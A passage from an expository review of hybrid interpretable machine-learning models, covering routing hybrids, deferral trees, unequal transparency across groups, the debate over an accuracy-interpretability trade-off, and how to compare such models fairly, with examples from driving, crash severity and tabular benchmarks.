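An engineer can trace the forecast back to the lane and see how much the braking affected it. The real trees are bigger, averaging about six questions deep, but each path is still short enough to read.

Brewitt and colleagues compared the trees with an LSTM, a recurrent neural network, at three German junctions and a roundabout. The trees were about as accurate as the LSTM at two of the junctions and slightly less accurate at the third and at the roundabout. The LSTM was the most accurate overall. They think this may be because it received the raw movements instead of the named features. Training an LSTM on the same features would separate the accuracy lost through the features from the accuracy lost through the trees.

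The researchers marked the goals at each location by hand and trained separate trees for them, so a car at an unfamiliar junction would have no trees to use.

In return, a computer can prove that a statement about the trees holds for every possible input. Brewitt and colleagues translated the trees into logic and used a solver to check, for example, whether a goal's probability stays above a certain level whenever the car is in the correct lane for it. If the statement is false, the solver produces a counterexample. A proof covers situations missing from the test recordings, but it applies only to the model's forecasts, so a driver in the correct lane for an exit may still go somewhere else.

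## Sending each case to a readable model or to a black box

A routing hybrid uses a rule list, decision tree or other readable model to predict some cases and a black box to predict the rest. The decision trees that predict a driver's exit, by contrast, have to handle every car, including those for which a neural network would be more accurate. Because only one part of a routing hybrid makes each prediction, the black box can't cancel a rule the way a network can cancel a coefficient. If a rule applies, it fully explains the prediction, but the black box's predictions have no explanation.

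Most of the black boxes in this research are tree ensembles, such as random forests, AdaBoost and XGBoost, rather than neural networks. An ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds, so nobody can follow how it reaches a prediction even if each tree is readable.

### Rules that handle only some cases

*Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) uses two sets of if-then rules. If a case satisfies any rule in the first set, the model predicts "yes". If it satisfies only rules in the second set, the model predicts "no". All other cases go to the black box. A second version uses a weighted sum of the variables and sends a case to the black box when the sum falls between two thresholds.

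Wang and Lin define transparency as the share of cases that the readable model handles. The word usually means how far people can directly understand a model's structure, as it does in Vidal and Ferry's *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). A hybrid with 70 per cent transparency in Wang and Lin's sense still uses a fully opaque model for the other 30 per cent of cases.

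Suppose the rules are right in 90 per cent of their cases and the black box in 95 per cent of the rest. The overall accuracy is

0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.915, or 91.5 per cent.

Training looks for the rules that minimise

Loss = error + α₁ · (number of conditions in the rules) − α₂ · transparency

With five conditions, α₁ = 0.001 and α₂ = 0.05, the loss in this example is 0.085 + 0.005 − 0.035 = 0.055. If the black box alone were right in 93 per cent of cases, its loss would be 0.07. Training would therefore select the hybrid, although it is 1.5 percentage points less accurate. The analyst decides how much accuracy to give up for transparency by setting α₂.

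### Accuracy against transparency

Wang and Lin describe four hybrids in detail for two datasets. One dataset is a US census sample, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The other is a survey of young people's exposure to violence, used to predict delinquency.

| Hybrid | Transparency | Accuracy | Same black box alone | Best tree or rule model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
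| Census, rules and AdaBoost | 71.6% | 85.0% | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| Census, weighted sum and AdaBoost | 39.0% | 86.1% | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| Delinquency, rules and XGBoost | 80.0% | 90.6% | 90.4% | 88.6% |
| Delinquency, weighted sum and AdaBoost | 85.5% | 90.6% | 90.3% | 88.6% |

The delinquency results are more impressive than the census results. Two short rules handle 80 per cent of the delinquency cases with no loss of accuracy, and the hybrid is two points more accurate than any tree or rule model alone. But its 0.2-point lead over XGBoost amounts to only about two people in the test data. On the census data, the hybrid with rules is no more accurate than an ordinary decision tree, which handles every case. Its only advantage there is that its two rules are shorter than the tree.

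The trade-off is clearer in the other two datasets, which are used to predict whether drivers will accept a coupon and whether New York police will frisk someone they have stopped. In both, accuracy falls steadily as transparency rises. For the coupons, AdaBoost is right 77.4 per cent of the time and the best readable model 67.8 per cent.

Wang and Lin used neural networks as black boxes in only two tasks, both with text, alongside XGBoost, and published the results as curves. When they predicted whether readers would find a review of a doctor useful, accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster as transparency rose. When they predicted a film's financial success from its reviews, hybrids with rules slightly outperformed the black boxes at low transparency, but the test data contained only 124 films. The method works with any network because it needs only the black box's predictions, but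 it is much less certain how much transparency a network's users could gain without losing accuracy.

### Finding the best rule list

Wang and Lin's training method makes random changes to the rules, so repeated runs can produce very different levels of transparency. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) reports that Pan, Wang and Hara tried to give analysts more control in 2020 with the companion rule list. It puts the rules in a fixed order, and the analyst chooses the rule after which the black box takes over. A list of three rules therefore gives three hybrids, each more transparent than the last.

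Ferry and colleagues found that this method was also unstable. They tested it on COMPAS, a set of records of Florida defendants that researchers use to predict reoffending. In half of the runs, an analyst who wanted at least 50 per cent transparency would have had to accept about 75 per cent.

Their own method, HybridCORELS, lets the analyst set a minimum transparency and then searches for the best rule list that meets it. It starts with an empty list and adds one rule at a time. For each list, it calculates the lowest loss that any longer version could reach:

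(errors the rules already make + errors no model could avoid) / number of cases + λ · (number of rules + 1)

An error is unavoidable when two cases have identical features but different outcomes. Suppose a list of two rules makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases, 10 more errors are unavoidable, and each rule adds a penalty of λ = 0.01. Any longer list that starts with these two rules has at least three rules, so its loss is at least 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. If the search has already found a list with a loss of 0.075, it can discard all extensions of the two-rule list without checking them.

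If the search finishes, the result is provably optimal, but only for the training data and the candidate rules the analyst supplied. Ferry and colleagues supplied at most 300 candidates and stopped each search after an hour.

One version of HybridCORELS trains the black box first, as all earlier methods did, so the rules can take over cases that the black box is already known to get wrong. The other version trains the rules first, so the black box can specialise in the cases they leave. The black box still trains on all the data, but each of those remaining cases gets exp(α) times the weight of the others, or 2.7 times when α = 1. The drawback of this version is that learning the rules requires assuming that the black box will make only unavoidable errors.

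Specialisation improved AdaBoost's accuracy on the cases sent to it by up to 2.3 points. In that hybrid, the readable model handled at least 95 per cent of cases, so overall accuracy rose by only about 0.1 points. Ferry and colleagues report that their hybrids perform as well as a black box alone, and sometimes better. All their black boxes were tree ensembles.

### Why a hybrid might generalise better

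Ferry and colleagues illustrate the possible benefit with a map of 36 squares, each of one of two colours. A black box that can colour every square separately can produce 2³⁶ maps, or about 69 billion. If the middle 16 squares form four blocks of a single colour each, a simple model can colour the blocks and leave the other 20 squares to the black box, which reduces the number of possible maps to 2²⁴, or about 17 million. With fewer possible maps, a wrong one is less likely to fit the training data by chance.

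They also prove a bound on the probability that the error exceeds ε. Let C be the transparency, M the number of training cases, and Hₛ and H꜀ the numbers of possible readable models and black boxes:

(1 − H꜀)Cᴹ + (1 − Hₛ)(1 − C)ᴹ + H꜀[(1 − C)exp(−ε) + C]ᴹ + Hₛ[C·exp(−ε) + 1 − C]ᴹ

As transparency rises, the third term grows because fewer cases are left to test the black box, and the fourth shrinks because more cases test the rules. The bound is therefore tightest at some level in between, which Ferry and colleagues call a "sweet spot". Their proof assumes that a perfect hybrid exists and that the analyst already knows how to divide the cases. They warn that the bound is loose and that analysts should find the best transparency by experiment.

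The bound also doesn't show that a hybrid generalises better than a black box. If a perfect black box exists too, its standard bound is H꜀ · exp(−εM), and whenever that is below 1, the hybrid's bound is at least as high. The formula counts every map the black box could draw, including all the colourings of the middle squares, so it doesn't reflect the saving in the example.

### Multistage Defer Trees

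*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rule list with a series of small decision trees. Each branch of a tree ends by either making a prediction or deferring the case to the next tree. Cases that every tree defers go to a black box, usually XGBoost. Training penalizes each split in a tree by τ and each deferral by η.

If the first tree is already optimal, growing it further wouldn't help. Suppose a branch defers n cases. A subtree that replaced it would need at least 1 + ηn/τ end points to match the black box's accuracy on those cases, so it would be no improvement over deferring. With η = 0.1, τ = 2 and 200 cases, it would need at least 11 end points.

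Heile and colleagues therefore refit the models after each stage with new weights. Deferred cases have a weight of 1, and every other case has the weight

(1 − μ)(1 + d)^(−γ)

where d is its distance from the nearest deferred region. With μ = 0.2 and γ = 2, a case at distance 1 has a weight of 0.2. The next black box and tree can then concentrate on the difficult region while still learning from similar cases nearby. Training on the deferred cases alone would make overfitting more likely. The price of a split can also fall in later stages, which makes more detailed trees worthwhile.

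The table compares test accuracies when the trees may send at most 25 per cent of cases to XGBoost. The last column gives the share they actually sent.

| Dataset | Single tree | Multistage trees with XGBoost | XGBoost alone | Sent to XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 93.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 15% |
| California house prices | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 21% |
| Wine quality | 83.4% | 87.9% | 88.6% | 20% |
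| Census income | 86.0% | 86.7% | 87.0% | 22% |
| RL (a benchmark dataset) | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% | 14% |

The hybrid nearly matches XGBoost on most datasets, but it is three points behind on RL. The trees had to defer about 40 per cent of cases to come within two points on all 25 datasets. None of the earlier methods tested could do this without deferring most cases. Two points is a lenient standard for some datasets, though, since a single tree is within about one point of XGBoost on the census data.

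On every dataset, the readable part also needed an average of at most 7.5 yes-or-no questions per case to come within two points, with up to 50 per cent of cases deferred. XGBoost uses about 5,500 such questions for each deferred census case.

### Who receives a readable decision

A routing hybrid can give readable decisions to some groups of people more often than to others. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) reprint an example in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, a rule list for the COMPAS data. Two of its three rules apply to people aged 30 or over and the third to people aged 24 to 30, so a random forest decides every case in which the defendant is under 24.

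They measure disparity as the highest transparency for any group minus the lowest. If rules handle 80 per cent of one group's cases and 50 per cent of another's, the disparity is 0.3. They tested the methods of Wang and Lin and of Pan and colleagues, and both versions of HybridCORELS, always with random forests as the black boxes. The data covered reoffending, income and employment, with groups defined by age, gender and race.

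In several cases the disparity was close to its maximum of 1, meaning that one group almost always received readable decisions and another almost never did. On COMPAS, Wang and Lin's method generally gave African-American defendants fewer readable decisions than other groups. Disparities were largest when overall transparency was between 25 and 75 per cent, partly because very high or very low transparency limits how much groups can differ. If 95 per cent of all decisions are readable, for example, a group that makes up half the data must receive readable decisions in at least 90 per cent of its cases.

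Jabbar Zare and colleagues then changed HybridCORELS to reject any rule list with a disparity above 0.05 in the training data. The disparity also fell sharply in the test data, while accuracy barely changed and the lists became only slightly longer. This is possible because many rule lists are about equally accurate, so the search can usually find a fairer one.

Equally accurate models often differ in whether they give a particular person a readable decision, and the limit didn't help with this. Equal transparency also doesn't guarantee equally good decisions, because a rule may be less accurate for one group than for another.

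### Where the dangerous cases go

The overall transparency figure can be misleading about safety. Suppose a model forecasts whether each of 10,000 pedestrians will step into the road, and 50 do. Rules handle 9,500 people who are clearly staying on the pavement, and a black box handles the other 500, including all 50 who step out. The transparency is 95 per cent, but no rule explains the forecast for anyone who was in danger.

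Something similar happens in Wang and Lin's rule-based hybrid for census data. Both of its rules predict a low income, so every prediction of a high income comes from AdaBoost, the black box. If a hybrid for predicting whether a pedestrian will step into the road had rules only for "no", a safety engineer could read many of the reasons for not braking but none of the reasons for braking.

The penalty on rule length makes this outcome more likely for rare events. Each case that a rule handles can lower Wang and Lin's loss by at most (1 + α₂)/N, where N is the number of cases. With α₁ = 0.01 and α₂ = 0.1, a rule with three conditions must handle at least 2.7 per cent of cases to offset its penalty. Training would never add such a rule for a danger that arises in 0.5 per cent of cases. Before the search begins, Ferry and colleagues also drop candidate rules that apply to less than 1 per cent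 of cases.

The results from Heile and colleagues show that the black box gets the harder cases. In all nine datasets where they compare the two groups, a single tree with deferral had a higher error rate on the cases it deferred than on those it kept. For bike rentals, its error rate was 14.9 per cent on the deferred cases and 1.6 per cent on the others. The next table shows the same pattern for the multistage trees. Its last column combines the published deferral rates and accuracies.

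| Dataset | Sent to XGBoost | Accuracy on those cases | Overall accuracy | Share of all errors in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 19% | 88.0% | 97.3% | 83% |
| Bike rentals | 15% | 80.8% | 94.9% | 57% |
| Census income | 22% | 70.5% | 86.7% | 49% |
| COMPAS | 12% | 63.5% | 66.9% | 14% |

On the phishing data, the hybrid can explain 81 per cent of its predictions but only 17 per cent of its mistakes. On COMPAS, the errors are spread almost evenly, probably because reoffending is hard to predict for every defendant. Retraining XGBoost for the deferred cases made it smaller but no more accurate on them.

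This evidence comes from ordinary tabular data with XGBoost as the black box, not from driving or medicine, and a difficult case isn't necessarily a dangerous one. But it shows that most of the errors can occur in the cases without an explanation.

The division of cases could still be useful as a warning. A car could slow down whenever no rule applies, although it would do so very often if the rules left 15 to 40 per cent of cases to the black box. Developers could also report transparency and error rates separately for dangerous situations. They could adapt the check that Jabbar Zare and colleagues added to HybridCORELS to require a minimum transparency for those situations, provided some of the candidate rules apply to them. The rules might then be less accurate there than the black box they replace, so developers would need to test them before relying on them.

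## Whether accuracy must be given up, and how to measure it

In a routing hybrid, an analyst can raise the transparency and measure how accuracy changes. In most other hybrids, both parts contribute to every forecast, and researchers often report that providing an explanation did not reduce accuracy. The significance of that result depends on how much the interpretable part restricts the model.

### When equal accuracy is the expected result

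Restricting a class of models can't improve the best possible fit to the training data, because the larger class includes every model in the smaller one. A class of large neural networks, for example, contains close approximations of every logit. A restriction can still improve forecasts for new cases, since a flexible model also learns chance patterns in the sample.

In this invented example, each model class's error is the lowest it could reach with unlimited data, plus the extra error from choosing a model using limited data.

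| | Lowest possible error | With 500 training cases | With 50,000 training cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | 10% | 10 + 1 = 11% | 10 + 0.1 = 10.1% |
| Neural network | 7% | 7 + 6 = 13% | 7 + 0.6 = 7.6% |

The restriction raises accuracy by two points in the small sample and lowers it by 2.5 points in the large one. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) treats interpretability as this kind of constraint and shows that any relationship between it and accuracy is possible. The small Optima travel survey resembles the middle column, because the hybrid needed the expert's full formula to avoid overfitting the survey data.

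Many hybrids don't restrict the network at all. In an additive hybrid whose network sees every input, the score is

score = β · x + r(x)

With β = 0, the hybrid is the plain network, so it can match anything the plain network does. A large enough network can also approximate β · x by itself, so adding that term gives the hybrid no new capability. The two should therefore be about equally accurate, apart from differences in how well training goes. In the vehicle model by Ghoul and colleagues, for example, the network received the same positions and headings as the rules, and adding the rules changed the final error by one centimetre. We should expect a change this small whether or not the rule coefficients are meaningful.

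Accuracy can fall only when the explanation limits the forecasts. The L-MNL keeps time and cost out of the network, so it can't learn that some travellers mind delay more than others. A strict concept layer lowered accuracy by 0 to 24 points. Rügamer's correction after training doesn't reduce accuracy because it leaves every forecast unchanged. The loss to measure is the restricted model's error minus the error of the same network without the restriction.

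### The case against a general trade-off

Many researchers assume that readable models predict less accurately. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes accuracy as generally falling when explainability rises. The best-known critic of this view is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that smooth trade-offs are unusual in data with meaningful features, and that belief in them discourages people from trying to build a readable model.

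The theory behind this position starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class F as

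{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

where L is the loss on the training data, f* is the best model in the class and θ is a tolerance chosen by the analyst. If the best model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and θ is one point, the set contains every model that is wrong in at most 11 per cent.

A simple and accurate model is more likely to exist when the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict nearly as well as the best one, is large. An accurate complex model then has many similar models around it that do almost as well. If simple models are spread densely enough through the complex class, at least one of them will be among these. Semenova and colleagues looked for signs of this in 52 datasets, using ever deeper decision trees and polynomials of ever higher degree. In all 52, as complexity grew, the share of models in the class that were nearly as good as the best one shrank, while the training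 error fell at first and then levelled off.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why this should happen most often when data are noisy, meaning that identical cases can have different outcomes. Noise makes complex models generalise badly, so the analyst moves to a simpler class, where a larger share of the models are about equally good. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives an example from Rudin's work on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The power company's engineers could read the logistic regression, however, and their comments helped her team find faults in the data, which made the forecasts more accurate.

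The argument holds only if the simple class approximates the complex one well and somebody can find the simple model, which can be a very hard search. Near-equal accuracy also makes explanations less certain. Breiman originally pointed out that two analysts could fit equally good models to the same data and draw different conclusions about how the world works. A planner may find a readable model in the Rashomon set that loses no accuracy, while another model in the same set implies a quite different value of time.

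### Where gaps remain

Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate in image recognition and language, where the input more or less determines the right answer. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she co-wrote, went further and claimed that many methods make vision networks interpretable without sacrificing accuracy. It cites, among other works, the concept bottleneck model by Koh and colleagues. That model matched an ordinary network's accuracy on knee x-rays but not on birds, so it supports the claim only for the x-rays.

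The gap is much larger in an example from pure mathematics. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients*, Butbaia, Lee and Ruehle (2025) tried to predict whether Kronecker coefficients, which are whole numbers from the theory of symmetry, are zero. Their interpretable models, from which they derived explicit formulas, were right about 83 per cent of the time, compared with more than 99 per cent for a transformer. Every case has a definite answer, so the formulas' errors come from patterns they miss rather than from noise in the data.

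Interactions between variables can also open a gap when the data are noisy. Galvão and Moral (2025), in *Asymptotic Consistency and Generalization in Hybrid Algorithms*, simulated data from a known formula:

y = 10 sin(π x₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

They added 45 irrelevant variables and compared several methods. With 500 cases, the lasso, a linear regression that drops weak variables, had a typical error of 2.65. CatBoost, a tree ensemble, had an error of 1.56. Noise alone would produce an error of about 1. Much of the gap between the two methods comes from comparing the ensemble with a linear model. A model that adds up one curve per variable could fit every term except the first and would still be readable. Rudin makes the same complaint about Breiman. She thinks he saw a trade-off because he counted only linear models and the crude decision trees of the 1980s as simple.

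Rudin's own group no longer treats the accuracy gap as rare. Heile and colleagues, including Rudin, write that simple models match black boxes mainly on noisy data and that a gap remains elsewhere. In their main comparison, XGBoost is more accurate than a carefully optimised single tree on 16 of 17 datasets. The median difference is only 1.5 percentage points, but the difference exceeds two points on six datasets.

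A small difference in accuracy can be a large relative difference in error rate. On the phishing data, the tree is right 95.3 per cent of the time and XGBoost 97.3 per cent. Their error rates are therefore 4.7 and 2.7 per cent, so the tree makes about three quarters more mistakes.

Forecasting what road users will do falls between these cases. Outcomes are noisy because two pedestrians in the same situation may do different things, and noise favours simple models. But a crowded junction also involves many interactions that a short list of rules may not approximate, which favours networks. So we can't tell from the theory whether an interpretable model of road users has to be less accurate.

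### Comparisons across many datasets

Reviews of older work find little difference in performance between interpretable models and neural networks on tabular data. One kind of interpretable model, the generalised additive model, adds up one smooth curve per variable, so a person can plot each variable's effect. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, collected 143 papers with results on 430 datasets. Neither kind of model was consistently better on the most commonly reported measures. Networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more variables, though this advantage narrowed over the years. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tuned seven additive models and seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs, and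 also found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

Doohan and colleagues searched for papers in November 2024, and most of the networks in their sample were of the simplest kind. The strongest methods for such data have improved greatly since then. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public leaderboard for them, and *TabAbax* (2026) reports the leaderboard's results as of November 2026 for 99 methods on 51 datasets. The leaderboard ranks methods by Elo rating, as in chess. A 400-point lead corresponds to winning about 91 per cent of comparisons, and a random forest with default settings is rated 1,000 (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026).

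| Method | Elo | Share of comparisons won | Average distance from the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 91.6% | 7.6% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,336 | 53.8% | 18.1% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine, tuned | 1,220 | 41.2% | 21.2% |
| Random forest, tuned | 1,138 | 32.6% | 23.4% |
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 16.5% | 34.6% |

The last column shows the average reduction in error from using the best method on each dataset. An analyst couldn't know in advance which of the 99 methods would be best, so this average overstates what they would gain by switching.

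The Explainable Boosting Machine, a readable additive model, does better than the random forest, which is not readable. Its ratings imply that it would beat XGBoost on about a third of datasets, but TabPFN-3.5 on only about 2 or 3 per cent. Rudin's 2025 statement that neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems is therefore hard to defend for tabular data in general, although *TabArena* doesn't separate noisy datasets from the rest. The gap between the leading method and the best linear model also seems to be growing. It was 650 points in June 2025 and 969 by November 2026, though ratings depend partly on which methods are included.

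The choice of interpretable model also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the outcome was a number, Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression were clearly the most accurate, and linear models were the least accurate. When the outcome was one of two classes, most methods' results overlapped and there was no stable ranking. The study included no black-box models, so it doesn't measure the accuracy gap between them and interpretable models, but it shows how an analyst who tries only a linear model could overestimate that gap.

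All of these comparisons are between different kinds of model. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) makes a matched comparison, in which only the readable part changes. It replaces the last stage of TabICL, a foundation model, with a weighted average of the outcomes of known cases, so a user can see which cases influenced a prediction and by how much. On 55 datasets, three versions of this model had mean accuracies between 82.79 and 82.88 per cent, compared with 82.91 per cent for the same network with an ordinary last stage, trained in the same way.

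The loss in accuracy is at most 0.12 points, and the comparison is fair. But similarity between cases still depends on the network, which represents each case as 512 numbers with no stated meaning. A loan officer could see that a decision rests mostly on five earlier borrowers without learning why the model treats them as similar. The restriction is mild, so we would expect a small loss, given the argument about nested classes.

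### Crash severity and medical risk

Road-crash researchers often claim that hybrids combine the advantages of both parts. *From Canopy to Collision* (2026), a study of vehicles hitting trees, describes joining statistical models to machine learning as a way to improve accuracy while retaining interpretability. One such design, *an integrated data and theory driven crash severity model*, combines a multinomial logit with learned embeddings for categories such as road type or weather, much as the E-MNL does for travel. As with the E-MNL, training the same embeddings and network without the logit would test whether it reduces accuracy.

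*Convolutional Neural Network Learning Approaches for Driver Injury Severity Classification* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares its neural model with five other approaches on single-vehicle crashes from 2010 to 2016, and the neural model predicted injuries best. The paper also compares the network's marginal effects (how much the predicted probability of an injury changes when one variable changes) with those of a mixed logit, and concludes that the network reveals similar relationships. This is useful evidence that the network behaves sensibly, but an analyst has to run the network to get these effects, and the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy, if any, is lost by making part of a model interpretable.

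The knee x-ray study by Koh and colleagues is a better test. Its concept layer hardly changed accuracy compared with a network trained on the same labels. But doctors grade knees by the concepts in that layer. The result may not extend to predicting who will die of pneumonia or whose knee will get worse, because those outcomes may depend on signs that nobody has named.

Average accuracy is a particularly poor guide to safety in these fields. *Deep Learning, Machine Learning, or Statistical Models for Weather-related Crash Severity Prediction* compared two statistical models, two tree ensembles and two neural networks. Predictions were best for crashes that damaged only property and worst for those with severe injuries. Because severe injuries are rare, a model can predict them poorly and still have high overall accuracy.

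### How an average can hide a worse tail

Suppose that two models forecast the positions of 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 10 are about to step in front of a car.

| | Error in 990 ordinary cases | Error in 10 dangerous cases | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 m | 1.00 m | 0.505 m |
| Model B | 0.46 m | 3.00 m | 0.485 m |

Model B's average error is about 4 per cent lower, and it would rank higher in most published tables. But when a car has to brake, its forecasts are three times as far off as the other model's. A researcher would see this by reporting the average error for the worst 1 per cent of cases, or for people entering the road.

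A test also needs enough dangerous cases. If a model catches all 10 people who step out, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would require the model to catch about 300 such people without a miss. A random sample of ordinary traffic would need around 30,000 pedestrians to include that many, so developers have to collect dangerous situations deliberately.

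Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often events happen, can't replace this check. In the example, a model that gave every pedestrian a 1 per cent chance of stepping out would be perfectly calibrated overall, but a car could not use it to decide when to brake. Collision rates, missed events and false alarms each measure something that the average distance does not.

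### What a fair comparison needs

The most important requirement is a matched baseline, with the same inputs, tuning and training data as the hybrid. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the interpretable part with other changes. Some pedestrian hybrids, for example, also normalised the direction of travel or received the walker's destination. For vehicles, removing the goals altogether changed the results far more than removing the choice model did. Scores copied from other papers can't serve as a matched baseline. *XNNTab* (2025), an interpretable network for tabular data, takes its competitors' scores from their own papers, which used different training procedures, so small differences between its scores and theirs can't be attributed to interpretability. A second baseline, the best forecaster available for the task, shows how much accuracy a user would lose by choosing the hybrid.

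A fair comparison also requires putting the same effort into both models. Billa and colleagues point out that researchers usually run comparisons to introduce a new method, which can unintentionally bias the results in its favour. Rudin recalls that tables in machine learning papers were once full of tiny improvements that could come from different preprocessing or repeating a run until it gave the desired result.

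Intervals show how much a small difference is worth. Suppose that a hybrid and a black box predict the same 2,000 cases, and that only the black box is right in 110 of them and only the hybrid in 90. The black box leads by 20 cases, or one percentage point. The standard error of this difference is roughly

√(110 + 90) / 2,000 = 0.7 percentage points

so the 95 per cent interval for the hybrid's loss runs from −0.4 to 2.4 points. It includes zero, and many papers would report that the hybrid lost no accuracy. But it also includes a loss of two points. To support the claim, the researchers should state beforehand the largest loss they would accept, say half a point, and then show that the whole interval lies below it.

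*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends a complex model only if its extra accuracy is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. It leaves the person using the model to judge whether the gain is large enough.

This interval assumes that the cases are independent. If the 2,000 cases come from 200 people, the real uncertainty is probably larger, and the researchers should calculate it by resampling people rather than individual cases. The interval also reflects only one training run of each model. Repeating the training with several random seeds shows how much of the difference comes from the starting point.

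The split between training and test data should match the intended use. A planner who wants to forecast new travellers needs to test on new people, since testing on people who were also in the training data roughly doubled the apparent gain of a hybrid on Swissmetro. A car company needs to test on new junctions and preferably new cities. Billa and colleagues also tested models by leaving the highest, lowest or a middle quarter of the outcomes out of the training data and then predicting it. Similarly, a developer of pedestrian forecasts could train on ordinary walking and test on people who suddenly run. At every step, the model should receive only information available at the time of the forecast.

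A fair test of a hybrid should also report accuracy at more than one strength of restriction, because a single figure doesn't show whether the readable part affects the forecasts. If developers publish the accuracy at several settings, along with how much the forecasts change when they switch off the readable part, a buyer can see how much accuracy is lost for the explanation and how much of the forecast it covers.

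### Whether readable models help people notice mistakes

Giving up accuracy for an explanation makes sense only if the explanation improves people's decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether it does in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four randomised experiments, 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

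In the first experiment, some participants saw a model with two variables and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the coefficients, and the other half saw only the prediction. All the models were linear regressions that gave the same predictions for the ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation. Another group had no model.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-variable model were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-variable black box. Following the model more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were.

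More worryingly, participants who could see the model's coefficients were worse at correcting its mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, which made its prediction far too high for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who saw this coefficient had enough information to spot the problem, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than those who saw a black box. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, participants who saw the coefficients also made worse estimates than those who didn't, and those without any model did best. A second experiment with lower prices gave much the same results.

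The researchers suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the unusual apartment. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and those with a clear model corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a message that pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, and for them the disadvantage of the clear model practically disappeared.

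The participants were members of the public who judged one prediction after another. The experiments therefore bear more directly on a doctor or remote vehicle operator who has to decide quickly whether to trust a single forecast than on a safety engineer who has weeks to inspect a forecasting model. The pneumonia project shows that experts can find a dangerous pattern by reading a model. For the doctor or operator, a warning that the case is unusual may be more useful than a list of coefficients, and a black box can also be given such a warning. Developers who accept a loss of accuracy for the sake of human oversight should therefore test whether their own users catch more errors with the readable model than with a black box that has the same warning.
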